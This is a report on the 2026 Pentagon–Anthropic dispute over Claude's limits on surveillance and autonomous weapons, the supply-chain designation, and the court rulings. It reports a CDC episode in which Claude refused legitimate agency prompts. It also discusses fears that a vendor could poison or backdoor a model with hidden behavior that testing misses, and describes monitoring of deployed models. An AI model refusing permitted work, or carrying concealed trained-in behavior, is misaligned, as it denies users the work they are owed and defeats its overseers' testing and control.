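# The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute and whether an AI vendor's safety limits should count against it

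## How the dispute began and what the government did

The US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic are in a dispute over the limits that a supplier may put on military use of its AI. The dispute raises the question of whether a vendor's safety commitments should count against it, whereas critics of Grok, the model that Elon Musk's company xAI sells to the government, ask whether a poor safety record should.

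In early 2026 the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its model, Claude, with no vendor limits beyond those set by law. Anthropic gave up most of its conditions but refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would pick a target and launch the strike. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain procurements because its products could endanger government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

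### How Claude came into military use

Dario Amodei and other former leaders of OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei, its chief executive, often publicly advocates AI safety measures. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through Anthropic's partners in 2024. Work with the data-analysis contractor Palantir and with Amazon Web Services made Claude the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to run inside classified government networks, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic supplies to national security customers. Palantir also built Claude into its Maven Smart System, a digital mission-control platform that US forces used in the 2026 Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight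 Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

The fullest record of what came next is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the order Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. Lin ruled for Anthropic, and the government contests her reading of its motives, but most of the order's chronology rests on undisputed facts. According to the order, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the civilian government, announced a deal to supply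 Claude Gov to all three branches.

Anthropic's usage restrictions, the contract terms that forbid a customer certain uses of a model, were looser for Pentagon work than for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and even offensive cyber operations, but the two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, were in force the whole time. The Pentagon thus cleared the company and signed a large agreement with it on terms that the Pentagon later called intolerable, and its files contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. One thing that had changed by then was how much the military depended on Claude. Tiron (2026) reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that Claude was until recently the only AI system able to operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. A restriction that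 is harmless in a trial matters more when the customer has no alternative.

### The negotiation over all lawful uses

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began talks about deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon was preparing to give its staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon said it would add Claude only if Anthropic removed every usage restriction and accepted a clause covering all lawful uses by the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argued about the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language.

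Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. In a January 15 email, he presented the limits as a matter of knowledge about the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and said he did not want to second-guess the military on operations. Anthropic also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

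The difference matters to a buyer. The Pentagon could test an engineering judgment for itself, and better models could overturn it, but no test result would settle a point of principle, which is in effect a condition of doing business. Amodei seems to have accepted this, since the emails contain repeated offers to help the Pentagon switch vendors if it found the terms unacceptable.

Michael replied that the limits were unnecessary. He told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for either purpose, according to The Washington Times (2026). On this view, the dispute was over who decides how the military fights. Unlike an elected government, a company that keeps even a narrow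 veto shares in that decision without answering to voters. The Pentagon could add that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to let it use their tools in any lawful scenario.

Some evidence suggests that the two limits forbade some things that the law allowed. If they hadn't, they would not have restricted the Pentagon any further, and Anthropic would have had little reason to hold out for them. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cites a source who said the last deal Michael offered would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, their web browsing and financial information from data brokers. US agencies have generally treated purchases of such data as lawful. The account of the offer comes from one anonymous source, and the Pentagon might not call the practice mass surveillance.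 Still, the practice is the sort of case Amodei had in mind when he warned that the law lagged behind the technology.

Meanwhile the dispute had become public. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused the company of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering. On January 9, 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and in February he gave *The New York Times* an interview on the subject. People familiar with the talks briefed reporters on both sides' positions. Judge Lin's court, hereafter the California court, later found that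 the government had punished Anthropic for this publicity. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

### The ultimatum and the posts of February 27

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's worries "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. The meeting ended with a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on February 27 for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses.

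Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate the company a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defense needs, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the two limits.

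These threats are in tension. As the California court pointed out, compulsion under the Defense Production Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a threat to it. A military that relies heavily on one supplier has good reason to want either control of the product or a replacement for it, so the Pentagon's position could reflect a worry about dependence. It is much harder to explain as a fear of sabotage, because a buyer who suspects a supplier of tampering would be unlikely to force that supplier to keep delivering.

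Amodei answered in a public statement on February 26. He conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he wrote that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and that some were beyond what current technology could do safely and reliably. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

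At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. He directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using its technology, but gave agencies that relied on Claude, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that period.

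A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no business that dealt with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Axios reported that Michael was on the phone offering the company a deal as Hegseth posted. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. Anthropic said that evening that it would go to court over the designation, which it called "legally unsound" and "historically reserved for US adversaries", according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security* (2026).

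Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received a message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the next week or so, the Treasury, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security, the Securities and Exchange Commission and parts of Commerce cut off access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to use Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Few of these agencies have anything to do with autonomous weapons. Their internal messages show officials carrying out the president's instruction, with no sign of a separate inquiry into whether Claude was safe for their own work.

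### The formal designation

Hegseth's post announced the designation the week before the Pentagon formally made it. Michael signed off on a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter bearing that date on March 4. The Pentagon told the public on March 5. News reports often conflate these dates; Vincent, for example, puts the official designation in February. Vincent reports that in October, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the risk label was a pretext, partly because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before taking any administrative step.

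Hegseth relied on two laws. The letter that Lin examined invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), a defense procurement law. A parallel determination rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order that dates this determination to March 3 as well. Hegseth also wrote to congressional leaders and committees that the company's "restrictions on the use of its products and services" were themselves a source of national security risk.

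The notice Anthropic received was much narrower than the post on X. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Amodei read the notice as covering Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other suppliers. The broader threat still did damage. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

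Negotiations had not quite stopped. On the morning of March 4, two days after finishing the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with the memo. Late on March 5, Michael announced on X that there was no active negotiation. The same day, Amodei described the recent conversations as productive. Both statements may have been true, but of different days.

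### The phase-out and the Mythos talks

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the date as March 6. US forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran that week, according to Bloomberg Government.

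The removal was still unfinished on September 10, after the 180 days were up. Michael told reporters that day that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Palantir's Maven had switched months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes Michael as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". That is a sound reason to add vendors, though it does not by itself justify excluding one. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

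The California court suspended the February 27 directives and the Section 3252 designation on March 26 and struck them down in August. It never required the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Section 4713 designation stayed in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) still described that request as undecided on November 20.

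While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were seeking out Anthropic's next model. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. News reports from around that time, which the California court cites, said the Office of Management and Budget was drawing up rules for agencies to use Mythos. They also said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were already deploying it.

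The government submitted no evidence to Lin explaining why it would want to work with a company it had called an intolerable risk on finding software flaws. A defender of the designation could argue that this work differs from running a targeting system and that an agency can check the results without time pressure, but the government did not make that argument to Lin. The discussions about Mythos were still going on when Lin ruled in late August.

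## What the usage restrictions did and whether they were a security risk

The Pentagon complained that the two limits gave Anthropic an "operational veto" over the military. Whether they did depends largely on what Anthropic could do to Claude once the military was running it.

### Three layers of control

Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training the model to avoid certain tasks, running safeguards that monitor its use, and holding customers to a usage policy. These restrictions apply only partly to Claude Gov. Judge Lin described the differences in her August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying on Anthropic declarations that the government did not rebut.

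Anthropic shapes every version of Claude through training. As the D.C. Circuit recounted, the company has blocked Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of principles that include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Claude Gov has different guardrails from commercial Claude. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the D.C. Circuit, commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material, for example, but Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle it.

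The real-time safeguards on commercial Claude can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change the model's behavior.

The two limits were in the usage policy, which restricted military work only by contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would not have known if an analyst had broken the policy. It also could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. A deployed model is static, so Anthropic has to train a replacement to make any change. Before approving the replacement, the Pentagon and the cloud providers test it by giving it prompts that mimic real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

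The policy itself would therefore not have technically prevented an official from ignoring the two limits. But a model trained to respect privacy might refuse a surveillance task even if the contract permitted it. The D.C. Circuit stressed this, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

In California, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. The incident is good evidence that a vendor's training can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work, but Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid such refusals,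 so the incident is poor evidence about that model.

### The rule of any lawful use

The Pentagon objected to vendor limits before it made its risk finding. In Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026) committed itself to models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days to write the "any lawful use" clause into contracts.

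Under such a clause, the Pentagon has to reject any vendor limit that forbids more than the law does, however narrow the limit is and however good the vendor's reasons are. A limit that only repeats the law is redundant. Hegseth made no exception for limits based on a model's known weaknesses. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the demand "highly unusual language" for a contract, though other large AI companies accepted it.

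The rest of the memorandum helps explain the strictness. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute. In this view, a usage policy was another barrier. This gave the Pentagon a reason not to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, but it needed a further argument to treat Anthropic as a security threat. Emil Michael supplied that argument in his risk memo of March 2.

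### The claims in Michael's memo

Michael wrote that Anthropic's request for terms stricter than the law amounted to seeking an operational veto, and that this alone met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He then said the risk had "escalated" during the talks from a manageable business negotiation to an unacceptable threat. According to the California court, his four pages contain the government's whole rationale.

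Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of combat if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. By his account, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic could technically do this. In a court declaration on March 17, he still called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation.

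In response, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector swore that the company has no access to deployed models. Michael did not repeat his claim in his next declaration, a week later. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern", and Lin took this as a concession that the fear had been unfounded. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already had, and the government did not tell Lin that the audit had found anything malicious.

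Michael also warned of drift, saying Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic, but a static model cannot degrade in this way. The government shifted its argument to future models, which it said Anthropic could secretly "poison" before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle said the software could contain red-line restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

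Anthropic could train unwanted behavior into Claude, which is a more serious worry than a backdoor. It already trains values into Claude, so it would not need to plant anything resembling malware. Testers can learn how a model behaves on the prompts they try, but they cannot rule out different behavior on others. However, the government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon also decides when to deploy a new version and could keep using one it had tested. That would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's 30-day target, but the Pentagon set that target itself.

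If every vendor's model is equally opaque, only motive sets Anthropic apart. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a manipulation of Claude's design (Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the systems, instead of arguing in public. That is a good answer to the idea that Anthropic is a covert enemy, but a weaker one to the idea that a company with strong convictions, pushed into a contract it disliked, might let those convictions into its next training run. If that was the Pentagon's fear, it would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted all lawful uses, as Hegseth's ultimatum demanded. Lin drew the same conclusion from the government's statement that the risk existed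 "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

Michael later explained his claim that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain." He said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic was offering to relax its limits in particular cases, but a commander who had to call a supplier for permission in the middle of an operation would still see that as an approval role. The requirement would have applied only to uses covered by the two limits, and Anthropic had no means of stopping an officer who didn't call.

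In the memo, Michael also held Anthropic's publicity against it, writing that the company had used good-faith talks for its own public relations and had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. Yet his private exchanges with Amodei stayed respectful, and the Pentagon also aired its views publicly. Public criticism might show that a supplier is difficult or won't keep a negotiation private, but it is almost no evidence of whether the supplier would tamper with a model. Michael later cited a leaked internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon of lying, but the press report about that memo dates from March 4, after Hegseth had made the determination.

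Finally, Michael objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. His objection rested on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor working with the Pentagon. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or ethics, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit instead treated the incident as a dispute over what the contract allowed that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Michael's memo weakens that reading a little, since he wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use. But even a groundless question from a supplier can unsettle people who rely on its product in the field.

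### The argument that needs no backdoor

The Pentagon's best case starts from that last point and does not require Anthropic to have hidden access or ill will. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made this case in the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Along with the point about accountability to voters, the institute argued that a supplier that can withhold a critical tool or attach conditions to it can create an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

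O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, added that Anthropic had marketed itself as indispensable to American power. O'Neill argued that once a vendor is that deeply involved in national security work, the government may treat "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply-chain concerns.

A contract can do this kind of damage even if Anthropic has no technical control and cannot see prompts. It is unclear exactly what terms like "mass surveillance" cover, so an officer planning an operation may have to ask a lawyer whether a task is allowed. A contractor that built Claude into its own product might refuse a borderline task for fear of breaching its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic could also withhold its next model, which matters to a customer that wants every new model within a month.

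Anthropic's main reply, which Amodei had already given Michael, was that the limits reflect what Claude can do reliably. Its general usage policy covers "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". A buyer should want that information. If a manufacturer warns that a vehicle cannot carry a certain load, the army does not gain freedom of action by removing the warning from the contract.

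The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer usually warns the army and lets it decide, while Anthropic wanted to forbid the use. Reliability also explains the weapons limit better than the surveillance limit, since much of Amodei's concern was that AI surveillance would work too well for existing law to contain. That is a political judgment, and the institute reasonably argues that elected officials should normally make it.

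However, the argument from accountability is a better reason to leave Anthropic out of military systems than to call the company a threat. If the problem is that Anthropic sets conditions on use, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed this, and noted that the government can end a contract for its own convenience, order work to stop, or negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. The government objected that these tools would not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That is a real concern when Claude is built into other companies' products, but Michael did not raise it in his memo.

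In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) also distinguished refusing a product from punishing its vendor. They accepted that the Pentagon may demand products that meet its needs, since tanks and hand grenades have no ethical guardrails either, and that companies can decide whether to sell on those terms. But they considered "the Pentagon's vindictive threats" out of place. They also criticized Anthropic, calling its stand "primarily posturing" by a company that knew what to expect when it signed with the Pentagon and Palantir. If the public objects to AI surveillance or autonomous weapons, they argued, Congress should restrict them.

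Their argument relies partly on the leading models being nearly interchangeable, since users prefer the best one to a rival only about six times in ten. That was probably too optimistic about the Pentagon, which depended heavily on Claude in early 2026. Hegseth's January memorandum had already required systems built so that one component could quickly replace another.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's agreement shows that the Pentagon would accept some vendor safeguards. OpenAI published parts of the contract's wording on February 28, a day after reaching the deal. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract permits use "for all lawful purposes".

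In the leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He wrote the memo on February 27, before OpenAI had published any contract language, so the published terms are a fair test of his claim.

On weapons, the charge fits the contract wording fairly well. OpenAI's model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon could narrow this protection by changing its own policy. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today" and that later changes would not loosen it. But the only policy the published clauses cite in a dated version is the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The contract cites that directive for testing requirements, and the sentence about human control has no date.

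OpenAI also supplies the model only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone, and says this rules out fully autonomous weapons. It does make them harder to build, because a weapon that lost its connection would lose the model, but a weapon that stayed connected could still, in principle, take its instructions from the cloud.

OpenAI's surveillance terms changed within days. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing legal authorities, which would have left room for buying personal data from brokers. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans that explicitly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is close to the protection that Anthropic was reportedly refused, and it seems to go beyond existing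 law. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. After the amendment, "theater" is too harsh a word for these terms, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap for data that a system gathers incidentally.

Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics were asking why the Pentagon had agreed to terms it had just rejected from Anthropic. The reason may be that OpenAI accepted the principle of lawful use and tied most of its limits to existing law, whereas Anthropic insisted on limits of its own. That difference would matter to an official concerned mainly with who sets the limits.

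OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon does not support the claim that Anthropic was the greater operational risk. OpenAI runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's deployment, keeps "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines. It has security-cleared staff involved in the work and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Anthropic had no comparable view of Claude Gov in use and no way to intervene. If the danger is a vendor interfering with a model during an operation, OpenAI has far more technical ability to do so than Anthropic had. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

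## How the law excludes a supplier and why two courts disagreed

The government can hold a vendor's terms against it in three ways. It can buy a different product. It can make its own terms a condition of the contract, as Hegseth did with the "any lawful use" clause. Or it can bar other companies from using the vendor in their government work, so that a contractor has to drop the vendor to keep its own contract.

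The lawsuits were about the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which relied on two statutes and interferes with dealings between private companies. Anthropic and the Northern District of California both accepted that the Pentagon may buy from other suppliers, and Anthropic's complaint did not challenge the "any lawful use" policy.

### Two statutes with similar wording

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Two years later, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713, which dates from 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of agencies generally, but its wording differs in a few places that later mattered.

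| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or its data |
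| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same findings, plus the class of procurement actions the agency may take |
| Main further safeguard | A notice to Congress discussing the milder measures considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency head may delay in an urgent case |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and technology bought for them | The agency's own contracts and subcontracts for covered information technology |
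| Reviewing court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Under Section 3252, the supplier gets no hearing before the decision. Lin reasoned that Congress expected the targets to be hostile foreigners, who mostly have no right to a hearing. Under Section 4713, the supplier normally gets a hearing first. Congress also allowed only the D.C. Circuit to review action under Section 4713, which is why Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

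Neither statute let Hegseth exclude Anthropic from other agencies. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, a government-wide ban under the 2018 act would also have required exclusion orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to Anthropic. None of that appears to have happened.

### What a contractor could still do

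A hypothetical software company builds Claude into a command system for the Army, uses it as a coding tool on military projects, and runs a customer-service chatbot on it for a hotel chain.

Hegseth's February 27 post, with its ban on any commercial activity, would have forbidden all of this. Lin used much the same example in March, writing in the opinion reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that, under the post, a company with a Claude-powered customer-service chatbot could not be a defense contractor. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* pointed out soon after the post that there was no sign the Pentagon had put it into effect, but several law firms warned their clients anyway.

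The formal designations were narrower, though the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that they applied to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. Both cover the Army command system but not the hotel chatbot. The government told Lin that the Section 3252 designation kept Anthropic out of "procurements involving national security systems", which include systems for commanding military forces. The Section 4713 notice, as quoted in Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit, concerned Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's "covered procurements". Another law firm, Jones Walker, advised that this notice ruled Anthropic out as a subcontractor as well as a main contractor.

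It is less clear whether these laws cover the coding tool. The regulations under Section 3252 cover technology that a buyer acquires for inclusion in a national security system, but not equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". A coding assistant the programmers picked themselves seems incidental. Section 4713 lets an agency bar subcontracts that use the supplier to perform work for the agency, and it is less obvious whether a software subscription counts as one. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer added to the uncertainty by saying that the prohibition applied to all contracts with defense industry partners. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced "a compliance crisis" over products that contained work done with Claude's help.

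Justice Department lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it, since he had no authority to order it. On that view, the hotel chatbot was never at legal risk. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and at the March hearing the government's lawyer refused to agree to an injunction against it, saying the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce the post by denying new contracts, without comment, to companies that ignored it.

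A cautious contractor might therefore drop Claude everywhere. After the September ruling, when only the Section 4713 designation was in force, attorneys at Blank Rome still suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

### The California ruling

In the August 27 ruling, Lin made the March suspension permanent and sided with Anthropic on nearly every claim.

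Lin first considered whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that speech tied to a contract negotiation was not protected, and that it would have reached the same risk assessment if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected both arguments, reasoning that limits on the government's use of frontier AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a contract, and that the Pentagon had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute was in the press.

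Lin also relied on the fact that Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the February 26 statement was both a public criticism and Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, and Hegseth had already set February 27 as the deadline. The better evidence is the memo in which Michael gave Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for rating the risk higher. But he also listed the contract terms as a reason, so the memo alone does not prove that the Pentagon would have spared a quieter company.

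Courts give the government more leeway over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because a customer does not order third parties to stop dealing with a supplier. Lin wrote that the government would have lost even with this leeway, because its measures went far beyond guarding against a tampered model. When Lin asked at the hearing whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

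Anthropic also won on due process. A company has a right to be heard when the government both damages its reputation and takes away something it was legally entitled to, in this case the chance to compete for federal work. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before a hearing. At a hearing, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about how deployed models work that was behind Michael's main fear. Lin drew heavily on a case the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, in which the Pentagon had labeled the technology company Hesai a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit required the government to give notice and a chance to rebut the label beforehand, unless it could show a particular need for urgency.

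Lin held that Section 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", but Anthropic had argued openly for a contract term. Lin reasoned that the requirement that an exclusion be "necessary" would mean nothing if a vendor could become an adversary by being stubborn or asking probing questions.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had examined one. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any either. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that his office had taken over the task after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

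Lin found the designation arbitrary as well. Hegseth ordered it on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday. The only earlier document in the file was a contractor's due diligence report of February 26, which contained no evidence of the risks that the Pentagon later cited. The timing, the lack of evidence and the government's changing account of what Anthropic could do to Claude persuaded Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext. Lin also held that eight civilian agencies had acted without legal authority when they cut Anthropic off on the president's instruction.

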